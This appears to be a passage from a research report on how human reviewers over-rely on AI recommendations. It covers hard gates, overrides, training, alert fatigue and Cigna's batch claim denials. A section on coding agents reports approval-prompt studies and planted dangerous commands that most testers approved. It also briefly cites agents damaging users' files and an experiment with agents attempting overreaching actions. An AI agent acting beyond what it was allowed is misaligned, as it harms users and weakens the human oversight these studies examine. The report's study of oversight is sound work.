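If the warehouse recorded deliveries as reliable data, a program could compare the delivered and invoiced quantities without the clerk's entry. The company needs her only because the software can't read the delivery notes reliably. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a careful entry from a guess. Hiding the invoice quantity removes the easiest guess. She can still look it up elsewhere, but that takes about as long as reading the note.

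A mismatch should take the clerk no longer than a match. If she had to resolve each mismatch herself, she would have a reason to find out the billed quantity and type that, much as the hospital users typed values that kept the hard stop from appearing.

This gate does not catch a fraudster's change to the bank details, and the clerk may come to feel that typing the quantity is the only check needed.

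Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a longer sequence for harder questions, such as whether a company can stay in business. The accountant records her own estimate, sees the AI's answer with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and then signs a written conclusion that explains which advice she accepted and which she rejected. The researchers warn that compulsory checking can take up scarce time, become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view. They haven't tested whether the sequence improves accountants' judgments.

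The researchers tested how well a search program could find the pages behind 18 figures from three banks' annual reports. It ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. That could save an accountant a lot of searching, but the researchers point out that finding the page is different from verifying the figure on it. A gate that requires her to open the linked page ensures that she finds it, but not that she checks the figure.

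### Emergency overrides

Suppose a care home's heating oil supplier won't deliver until the company pays, but the gate blocks the payment because the delivery note for the last invoice is missing. Someone has to be able to release the payment quickly. If the clerk could do it alone, he could bypass the gate, so only a duty supervisor, or a deputy in his absence, can release it. The blocked screen should show the phone number to call.

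The supervisor should be free to accept any good reason, whereas the Philadelphia gate accepted only one without a phone call. The supervisor should also release the payment before completing the paperwork, because a ten-field form delays urgent cases as well as trivial ones.

The log should record who asked for the override, who released the payment, when the block began and ended, the stated reason, the AI's recommendation and which evidence was missing. A third person reviews every entry the next working day and adds whether the override was justified and whether the payment was correct. The clerk and the supervisor therefore know that someone will review what they did.

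The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the phone. Most invoices can wait until morning, but in a hospital a delayed drug may be more dangerous than a wrong one, so it can be safer to let the doctor go ahead and to alert a pharmacist at once. That makes the gate soft for those cases, which should be stated in the specification.

The override log also shows where the gate needs fixing. If the supervisor releases 40 invoices in a month and only three are urgent, the other 37 probably share a few routine causes, such as a warehouse that uploads its notes late. A month with no overrides may mean that there were no emergencies, or that staff have found another way around the gate. An occasional test call will at least confirm that the phone number for overrides works.

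### Testing the gate

The first tests check the gate for faults. The hospital team behind the emergency department gate found during testing that some orders went through without triggering it. Clinicians who typed the wrong details could not order for that patient for the rest of the visit. When the team launched the gate, it came on throughout the hospital instead of only in the emergency department, and they had to withdraw it and start again. The accounts team should check that its gate stops every invoice it covers and no others, that a typing mistake is easy to undo, and that the supervisor's override works when the server holding the delivery notes is down.

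A trial then shows whether the gate helps clerks catch errors. The company could assign invoices at random to the gated or the old screen and plant errors in both. It needs about 42 planted overbillings on each screen for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 60%, and somewhat more if a few clerks review them all. Some invoices should contain other planted errors, such as changed bank details, to show whether the gate draws attention away from them. The team should also compare underreliance, time per invoice and late payments.

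Rare harms take much longer to find. If the gate seriously delays one in 100 of the payments it covers, a trial with 50 gated invoices has a 60% chance of seeing no serious delay. A trial needs about 300 gated invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The company should therefore keep counting delays after the trial ends, and agree beforehand how many would make it switch the gate off.

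### When a gate becomes a formality

Completing the required step on every invoice doesn't show that clerks checked anything, because a hard gate allows no other result. Seeded errors are more informative. If the delivery note shows ten units and the supplier has billed for twelve, a clerk who types "12" has almost certainly copied the number from somewhere other than the note. If this happens on 40 of 100 such seeds, the gate did little more on those 40 invoices than make clerks type a number.

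The software's ordinary records also show warning signs. If an entry is made a second after the note opens, nobody has had time to read the note. Clerks may begin to report legible notes as illegible, or one colleague may approve every referred invoice within seconds. Where a gate requires a reason, clerks may enter the same sentence hundreds of times.

The most serious sign is work that disappears from the gate's records because people have found another route. For some years, US safety guidance recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, to reduce orders placed for the wrong patient. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) compared this limit with a limit of four across 3,356 clinicians and almost 4.5 million ordering sessions. Weatherford and colleagues explain that neither this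 trial nor several less rigorous studies found that the one-record limit reduced errors. Clinicians reported getting round the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally, and the updated guide no longer recommends the limit.

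## How training, forcing and other measures compare

Nobody has shown whether training or forcing functions do more to stop reviewers accepting wrong AI recommendations. There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to training, a forcing function, both or neither, and then plants errors in their queue. Separate experiments suggest that practice with the system's failures and some forcing functions help, and that briefings and general courses help less.

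### Experiments that come close

Skitka's flight simulation comes closest to comparing these measures directly. Crews with the fullest briefing followed the fewest wrong instructions, while displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Neither training nor the prompt helped the professional aircrews in Mosier's study. These results slightly favour training, but the prompt was about as weak as an interface measure can be, and it wasn't a forcing function because crews could ignore it without pressing anything.

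Other experiments don't directly compare training with forcing. The trial of the SLOW mnemonic gave the same doctors both the lesson and the on-screen checklist, so it couldn't separate their effects. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares an on-screen disclaimer about a language model's limits with two changes to the model's advice. One highlights the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The other is a mild forcing function because it implies the answer and leaves people to work it out. But a disclaimer isn't training, and the researchers acknowledge that a fixed one may stop working in long-term use.

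*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared three briefings in a hiring task. Despite the title, the experiment had no forcing function. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played the part of HR professionals. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's fit. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

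One group read only about how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic briefing | Error warning | Responsibility |
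|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led participants to open more pages and think more highly of their decisions, but it did not significantly improve their choices. The responsibility briefing had no significant effect on any of these measures. Within each briefing group, half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The format made no difference to their choices either.

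People who opened more detail pages tended to choose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. This may only be because careful people do both, since the warning increased the number of pages opened without clearly increasing the number of right choices. The warned group also spent less time on the applicants' overview pages for the first job, about two minutes compared with nearly four for the basic group.

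The task was too easy to be a strict test, since every group averaged more than four correct applicant choices out of five and had little room to improve. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed an average gain of half a correct choice. The abstract recommends telling people about system errors to improve decision quality, which goes further than the results support.

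Warnings did better in a newer set of experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify 60 images of tissue from fictitious patients with an AI's suggestions, then 25 images alone. The AI's mistakes were all of the same type. In the first experiment, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, people given a general warning about errors and bias were less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they classified images alone.

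The third experiment added a group without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's suggestions still made more errors than those who worked unaided. Warnings may have worked better here than in the cockpit because all the evidence was in the image and people had no joystick or map to deal with. An organisation can state the system's error rate instead of its accuracy at almost no cost, but it shouldn't rely on this alone.

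### Where the claim that forcing beats education comes from

The 2025 trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training can't show whether training or interface redesign works better, because it had no untrained group and no forcing function. Many people nevertheless believe that redesign works where training fails. AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, cites the trial as evidence that this is "a neurobiology problem" rather than "an education problem."

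The academic version of the claim comes from medicine, which Buçinca and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both cite as a source for the idea of forcing functions. But despite their name, the "cognitive forcing strategies" that doctors learn in class are a form of training.

The medical trials are easy to misread because of the shared name. Sherbino and colleagues' 2014 report of their trial with medical students is cited in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on clinical AI, as *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. A reader could mistake this for evidence against forcing functions. The students were given a lesson, so the result could be read as evidence against training. The trial didn't test a compulsory step in software, so it doesn't show that one would have done better.

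Clinicians in other medical trials did face a compulsory step, but none had to judge an AI's recommendation. The SLOW checklist did not make them more accurate. The hospital gates changed what they ordered, but the trials compared the gates with no intervention or a pharmacist's phone call, never with training. The meal experiment did involve AI, but it compared forcing with plain explanations, so it doesn't support the claim about education either.

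Forcing functions don't depend on the reviewer's memory or motivation. That is still a good reason to expect them to work better, but it doesn't show that they do. They failed in the psychiatric experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, which is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

### What the systematic reviews conclude

The two main systematic reviews seem to recommend different things. Goddard and colleagues reviewed automation bias in clinical decision software in 2012. According to Kupfer and colleagues, that review emphasised responsibility, information and training as successful remedies, and also noted that screen design matters, for example how prominently a recommendation is displayed. When Kupfer and colleagues tried responsibility and information on their hiring task, neither clearly improved people's choices.

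Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to April 2025 and concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They consider user engagement the most feasible and effective target for intervention, and propose explanations that prompt people to check the AI's recommendations themselves. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

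This does not favor forcing functions over training, because engagement is a goal, and practice with failures is also meant to increase it. The review covered the causes of automation bias, its links with other biases, explanations, knowledge of AI and individual differences, but not whether forcing works better than training. It also excluded preprints and conference papers, and computer scientists publish much of their interface research at conferences. Bengio and colleagues are similarly neutral, listing accurate expectations of the system and attention to mental shortcuts as possible remedies.

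### Changing what the AI shows

Some measures neither teach the reviewer nor make her do anything extra. They change the advice itself.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random and found that neither affected the decisions participants made without AI.

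Some participants also saw advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to favour calling the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. Half of these participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as to call for police help. The other half saw only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. With recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With flags, neither difference was significant. The non-experts showed the same pattern.

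The evidence on race is less certain than this suggests, because the estimate with flags was still 12% higher and chance could explain the gap between 12% and 54%. There is firmer evidence that wording affected how far people followed the model. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.8 when the biased model recommended it, but did not rise when the model raised a flag.

Flags may also weaken the effect of good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.6. The researchers measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so it is unclear how much useful advice people ignored.

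The invoice clerk's screen might show the flag "Price is 12% above the last order" instead of the current "Pay £4,180", leaving her to decide what to do. But flags can't help with invoices the system fails to flag, just as the software's marks didn't help Taib's mammogram readers with the cancers it left unmarked.

Another approach adds a second opinion from software. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the other showed a rating of the recommendation for the current case, as a number and a red, orange or green light. These physicians scored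 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't see the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups had training, so the trial tests what the cues add to training. The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues also made physicians less likely to follow good advice. If the cues helped only on the three cases with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The accuracy figure resembles Vicente and Matute's warning, whereas the light tells the physician which recommendations to doubt.

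The light gave physicians new information, which neither a lesson nor a 30-second wait provides. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, its color depended on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if it reached 100%. One of the three raters was therefore the model behind the advice. Physicians may have scored higher because they thought harder, or because they deferred to the light instead of ChatGPT.

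Deferring to the light can still be an improvement if the light is good. Suppose a similar light on the clerk's screen turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In 10,000 invoices with 200 errors, it turns red for 160 wrong recommendations and 980 right ones. A clerk who checks only the red ones can catch up to 160 errors but will miss the other 40, and she may have missed fewer of those without the light. An organisation can test whether the light has this effect by planting errors under a green light and comparing detection rates with and without it. The errors the light misses are likely to be ones that several models make, and other models may spot errors planted by hand more easily than these shared ones.

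The way a model explains its answer can also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report, describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, though this wouldn't help when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation.

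### The measures side by side

| Measure | When it acts | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right | Time cost | Known persistence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or instruction to verify | Before the work | People follow somewhat fewer wrong recommendations, or no fewer | Rarely measured | Minutes, once | One session | Several experiments, mixed results |
| General AI course | Before the work | No significant change after a short lesson | People rejected more right suggestions | Up to 20 hours, once | Unknown | Weak: one trial of a short lesson |
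| Practice with failures | Before the work | Missed first alarms fell from 80% to 18%; acceptance of a wrong diagnosis fell from 20% to 5% | Not reported | One session | About two hours | Two small laboratory experiments |
| Cognitive forcing function | At each decision | Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% in one experiment; no benefit in another | Accuracy probably fell by about five points | From seconds to a full review, every case | One session | Moderate, mixed results |
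| Hard gate | At approval | Fewer wrong-patient orders in hospitals; little evidence on AI advice | Can delay urgent work | Seconds, or hours if nobody can clear it | Unclear; one trial ran for six months | Large hospital trials without AI |
| Explanation that is easy to check | With the recommendation | From no effect to no errors accepted, depending on the task | Unclear | May save time | One session | Several experiments, mostly on artificial tasks |
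| Flag in place of a recommendation | With the advice | A biased model no longer swayed people | People probably made less use of a good model | Almost none | Eight cases | One large experiment |
| Accuracy cue and second rating | With the recommendation | Scores rose 7.6 points over right and wrong advice together | Not separated | Probably seconds | One 75-minute session | One trial with 72 physicians |

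The figures in the third column are not directly comparable across measures. Practice cut missed alarms by 62 percentage points, but only for the first alarm that the aid failed to raise. The effect had almost disappeared by the second, and the average over both alarms is about 33 points. Forcing cut overreliance by 16 points, which is an average over several errors per person.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Bahner's practised students did better than students who had only been told that the aid might fail, while forcing did better than plain explanations. Error rates differed as well. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals and half of the physicians' cases, and people who see that many errors may become wary without any intervention. Finally, no measure can help reviewers catch errors they can't recognise, and a line through a maze wall was much easier to recognise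 as an error than an unfamiliar diagnosis.

An organisation can rank measures for its own work by estimating how much each one reduces overreliance, how much it increases underreliance and how long it takes. Suppose the invoice team handles 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong. Suppose also that training cuts overreliance by ten percentage points, leaves underreliance unchanged and takes ten clerks three hours each, while a forcing function cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points, raises underreliance by one point and adds 20 seconds to every invoice.

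| | Training | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 20 | 40 |
| Extra right recommendations rejected | 0 | 98 |
| Clerks' time | 30 hours | 56 hours |
| Colleagues' time to clear wrong rejections, at ten minutes each | 0 | 16 hours |

The forcing function catches twice as many errors, but catching the additional 20 takes about 42 more hours of work, or roughly two hours each. Over the next 10,000 invoices, the training takes no more time if its effect lasts, while the forcing function takes another 72 hours. These figures are invented, but they show why how long an effect lasts matters as much to the choice as its size. Hardly any experiment has measured this beyond a day.

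### A combination worth testing

The most promising combination for the invoice team is practice on a batch with planted errors, followed by a screen where the clerk must enter the number of units delivered before she sees the AI's recommendation. Practice can teach her to notice changed bank details, which entering the units doesn't help with. The screen still makes her look for the delivered quantity on her 400th invoice of the week, when the effect of the practice may have faded.

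Practice and the required field might also add little to each other. A clerk who already reads every delivery note because of practice gains nothing from the field. A clerk who has to fill in the field may stop looking for the other problems she practised on. The team therefore needs results for each measure alone and for both together.

Because training can't be undone, the team could randomly assign clerks to practise now or after the trial. A screen can be changed back, so all the clerks could switch between the old and new screens in randomly chosen weeks. Switching screens from one invoice to the next would work less well, because a clerk who has just read one delivery note may read the next without being asked.

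Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught takes about 780 seeded errors across the two screens. Testing whether the new screen helps practised clerks ten points more than unpractised ones takes about four times as many, because that comparison splits the errors into four groups. At one seeded error per 100 invoices, the second test would require more than 300,000 invoices. A smaller team could test practice and the new screen together against its current process, then drop one and see whether detection falls.

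The team should include some seeded errors of types that neither the practice nor the field covers, and repeat the test after three months. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors permanently and pointing out the ones people miss, which would make practice a regular part of the job. If the team does this, it should give no immediate feedback on a separate set of seeded errors, so that it can still tell whether clerks have learned to find errors in general or only to recognise the kind it plants.

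## What high volume does to gates

Suppose 20 clerks share 10,000 AI recommendations a day, each about one invoice. If each clerk spends six hours on review, the team has 120 hours, or 43 seconds per invoice, while a proper check takes three minutes. If the software makes clerks wait 30 seconds before they can approve an invoice, they have 13 seconds left for everything else.

The company could hire more people. Spending three minutes on every invoice takes 500 hours a day, so the company would need 84 clerks instead of 20, plus some to cover illness and busy days. It could also accept a backlog. The 20 clerks can properly check 2,400 invoices a day, which leaves 7,600 in the queue. By the end of a five-day week, 38,000 invoices would be waiting, or almost 16 days' work. If the company does neither and the queue must be empty by evening, the clerks will check less, even if nobody decides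 that they should.

A compulsory wait can reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose that clerks properly check as many of 10,000 invoices as they can and approve the rest unread, at one second each. They have time for about 2,360 proper checks. A 30-second wait lengthens each unread approval to 31 seconds, which leaves time for only about 820. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the clerks pick invoices to check at random and a proper check always finds the error, the team catches 47 of the 200 errors without the wait and 16 with it. Clerks may look at the invoices while they wait, but they would have to catch about 17% of the remaining errors that way just to make up the loss.

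Any step that takes ten seconds per invoice adds 28 hours to this team's daily work, nearly a quarter of its time. Some steps add no time, because reviewers would do the work anyway. *If I Had All the Time in the World* describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's took no longer than those who saw it immediately, and they agreed with it less often. But radiologists have to read the image in either case, whereas the same step would add time for a clerk who would otherwise have pressed "Approve" after one second.

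### Habituation and alert fatigue

Even with enough time, people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that a person who sees a warning forms a mental model of it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning looks much the same, the person pays it less attention. Attention returns when the warning looks different, and also after a break from the warnings, because the model fades.

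*Alert fatigue* is a looser term for what happens to people who get too many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible mechanisms. One is habituation, or desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. The other is cognitive overload from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. A new design might help with desensitisation, but it won't reduce the number of items waiting for review.

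Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they looked at 260 computer security warnings a day for five days. Attention fell within each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined across the week. It fell less when the warnings' appearance kept changing, for example with a red background or a jiggling animation.

The researchers then tested whether habituation changes what people do. They built an app store and had 102 students use their own phones to choose, install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had been told never to install an app with any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on them. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After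 three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

These students saw only about five warnings a day. In the study's model, each warning with the unchanging design reduced the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%, and the average student saw 71 of them. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, but the decline continued over the three weeks. Habituation may not fully explain the decline, since students who installed a forbidden app also learned that nothing bad happened, as reviewers usually do when they approve a recommendation without checking it.

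People who have stopped reading a message can miss a change in it. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its contents changed. The invoice clerk is in a similar position, because a wrong recommendation appears on the same screen and in the same format as the hundreds of right ones before it.

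Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who have grown used to ordinary notifications respond less to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different or require a different response reduces this effect. If the invoice system shows its gate in the same grey box as "Your session will expire soon", clerks may have learned to ignore the box before they first see the gate.

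### Overrides in hospitals

Hospital software has interrupted clinicians with alerts for decades. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers, estimated that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range in 23 studies. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software there produced more than three alerts for every drug staff ordered for an inpatient.

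Many of these overrides are correct. A patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to monitor for side effects. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts compared overrides with patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. For allergy alerts, the figure was at least 63% in every study, but for alerts about patients with weak kidneys it ranged from 27% to 88%.

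A correct override still doesn't show that anyone read the alert. If 900 of 1,000 alerts are false alarms and a doctor dismisses all 1,000 unread, experts would judge 90% of her overrides appropriate. How quickly she dismissed them is better evidence of whether she read them. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* treats dismissal in under one second as a sign that a doctor probably didn't take in what the alert said. A hospital needs both measures, because a doctor can read an alert carefully and still be wrong to override it.

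People who get more alerts sometimes override a larger share of them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. Experts judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. This doesn't prove that the number of alerts caused the overrides, because a doctor who keeps prescribing the same drug against the software's advice will also keep triggering the alert. Doctors who see only one or two drug interaction alerts a day also override most of them, so fatigue can't be the only reason.

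Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital between September 2023 and March 2024 for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. One clinician said that someone entering orders quickly for many patients might click through an alert without paying much attention. Khan and Schnipper also cite a health system whose interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, an average of less than five seconds each.

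The interviews also suggest why there are so many alerts. Committee members said that the hospital preferred too many alerts to too few, partly because it feared that an inspector would blame it for something a clinician missed. It was reluctant to add new alerts, but rarely retired old ones. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The interviews covered a few people at one hospital, and about 430 others didn't respond to the invitation, so we can't tell how common these attitudes are.

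Alerts that clinicians usually override can still be worthwhile if the few they accept prevent serious mistakes. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 of the 69 studies reviewed found that alerts improved prescribing, though most of the studies were of poor quality.

Requiring a reason doesn't stop people from overriding. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed an alert for a year in 15 clinics. The alert suggested a drug when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The paper calls it a hard stop because doctors had to accept it, defer it or choose a reason for overriding it, although they could do any of these without a second person. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6% by choosing "remind me next visit", which required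 no reason. One doctor typed "x" as the reason, and another demanded the removal of an alert that stopped doctors from starting a visit.

Other reasons were sensible, such as a previous allergic reaction to the drug. The alert also helped. Doctors who saw it took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, against 34.6% where the alert ran invisibly, and their patients' blood pressure fell more. But patients reported four cases in which a doctor appears to have ordered the suggested drug by mistake. The software had already ticked the order, so a hurried doctor could place it by accident. The alert appeared only 1,243 times in the year, so these workarounds didn't depend on high volume.

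### Insurance claims denied in batches

A compulsory review can become cursory when one person handles tens of thousands of cases, as happened at the health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes per claim.

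Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for each diagnosis. It is an algorithm, but matching claims against a list doesn't require machine learning. When a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and a doctor signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Another doctor at the company denied 121,000 claims in two months.

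Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed it, told reporters that nobody reviewed these claims individually, and that reviewing them would mean hiring many more doctors. The company had chosen less checking over more staff or a backlog, and managers sent the doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared.

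The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong, though an outside reviewer later found that one denied blood test, which cost $350, had been justified. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so counting successful appeals would miss most errors. An organisation that relies on complaints to judge whether its gate works has the same problem.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

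Developers who use AI coding agents now get approval requests at a rate that few other jobs match. These agents write software and run commands on the developer's computer. Because a bad command can delete files or publish passwords, many agents ask the developer to approve each command first. The AI company Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

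An acceptance rate like this doesn't show how carefully people checked, because most commands are harmless. In a more revealing experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

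This experiment has three limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that replaces the prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. Finally, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% partly reflects which testers remained. But even 17% is very low, so fatigue from a long session can't explain most of the failure.

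The content of the prompts may explain some of it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show a single line of raw code. The line may show that the agent wants to run a script but not what the script does, so a developer won't learn much more by looking at it for longer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain the command's effect, and in 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

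Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to say no. It doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully, since plans probably give them more to disagree with.

Developers also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled. In August, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

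*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Knowing about the risk wasn't enough to prevent this. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices were more likely to do it than those who didn't, though they may know about such problems because they use agents more heavily.

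In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed 115 more and found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and time pressure. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also cite research on pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. Changes written with AI went through faster and with fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone. The changes written with AI may have been simpler, so this is weak evidence of careless review.

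Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested three ways of supervising an agent through a simulated day. The 113 participants either approved each action, left approval to an automated reviewer or wrote their own rules about things like spending and deleting. Those who wrote rules blocked fewer of the agent's overreaching actions than either of the other groups. Most of those actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

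### How long each study followed people

Findings from a single session can't show what happens after a month, and records from real work rarely show which cases were wrong.

| Evidence | Setting | Period | Were the wrong cases known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts in Poly and colleagues | Hospitals and clinics | From four days to ten years | Sometimes, from later expert review |
| Blood pressure alert in Samal and colleagues | 15 clinics | One year | No |
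| Denials reported by ProPublica | Insurance company | Two months | No |
| Claude Code acceptance rates | Real software projects | Not stated | No |
| App store in Vance and colleagues | Students' own phones | Three weeks | Yes |
| Brain scans in Vance and colleagues | Laboratory | Five days | Not relevant, as they measured attention |
| Anthropic's planted commands | Test environment | One session | Yes |
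| Interviews and surveys | People's own accounts | No fixed period | No |

Of these studies, only the app store study followed people for weeks and could also identify which decisions were wrong. Its warnings were soft gates and didn't come from an AI system. None of the studies planted wrong AI recommendations behind a hard gate and followed reviewers for weeks, so any conclusion about how well such gates work over time has to combine evidence from different kinds of studies.

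### Where hard gates hold

The usual argument for a hard gate is that people can't learn to dismiss it. This argument is strong when the software can identify the wrong cases by itself. If the app store had refused to install any app that asked for one of the four forbidden permissions, rejections would have stayed at 100% for three weeks, however bored the students became. A payment system that rejects every invoice without a purchase order number works as well on the 10,000th invoice as on the first.

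The argument is much weaker when the gate depends on a person's judgment, because reviewers can satisfy it mechanically, as Cigna's doctors did by signing every denial. A clerk with 400 invoices waiting has more reason to copy the number of units from somewhere else than a clerk with 40.

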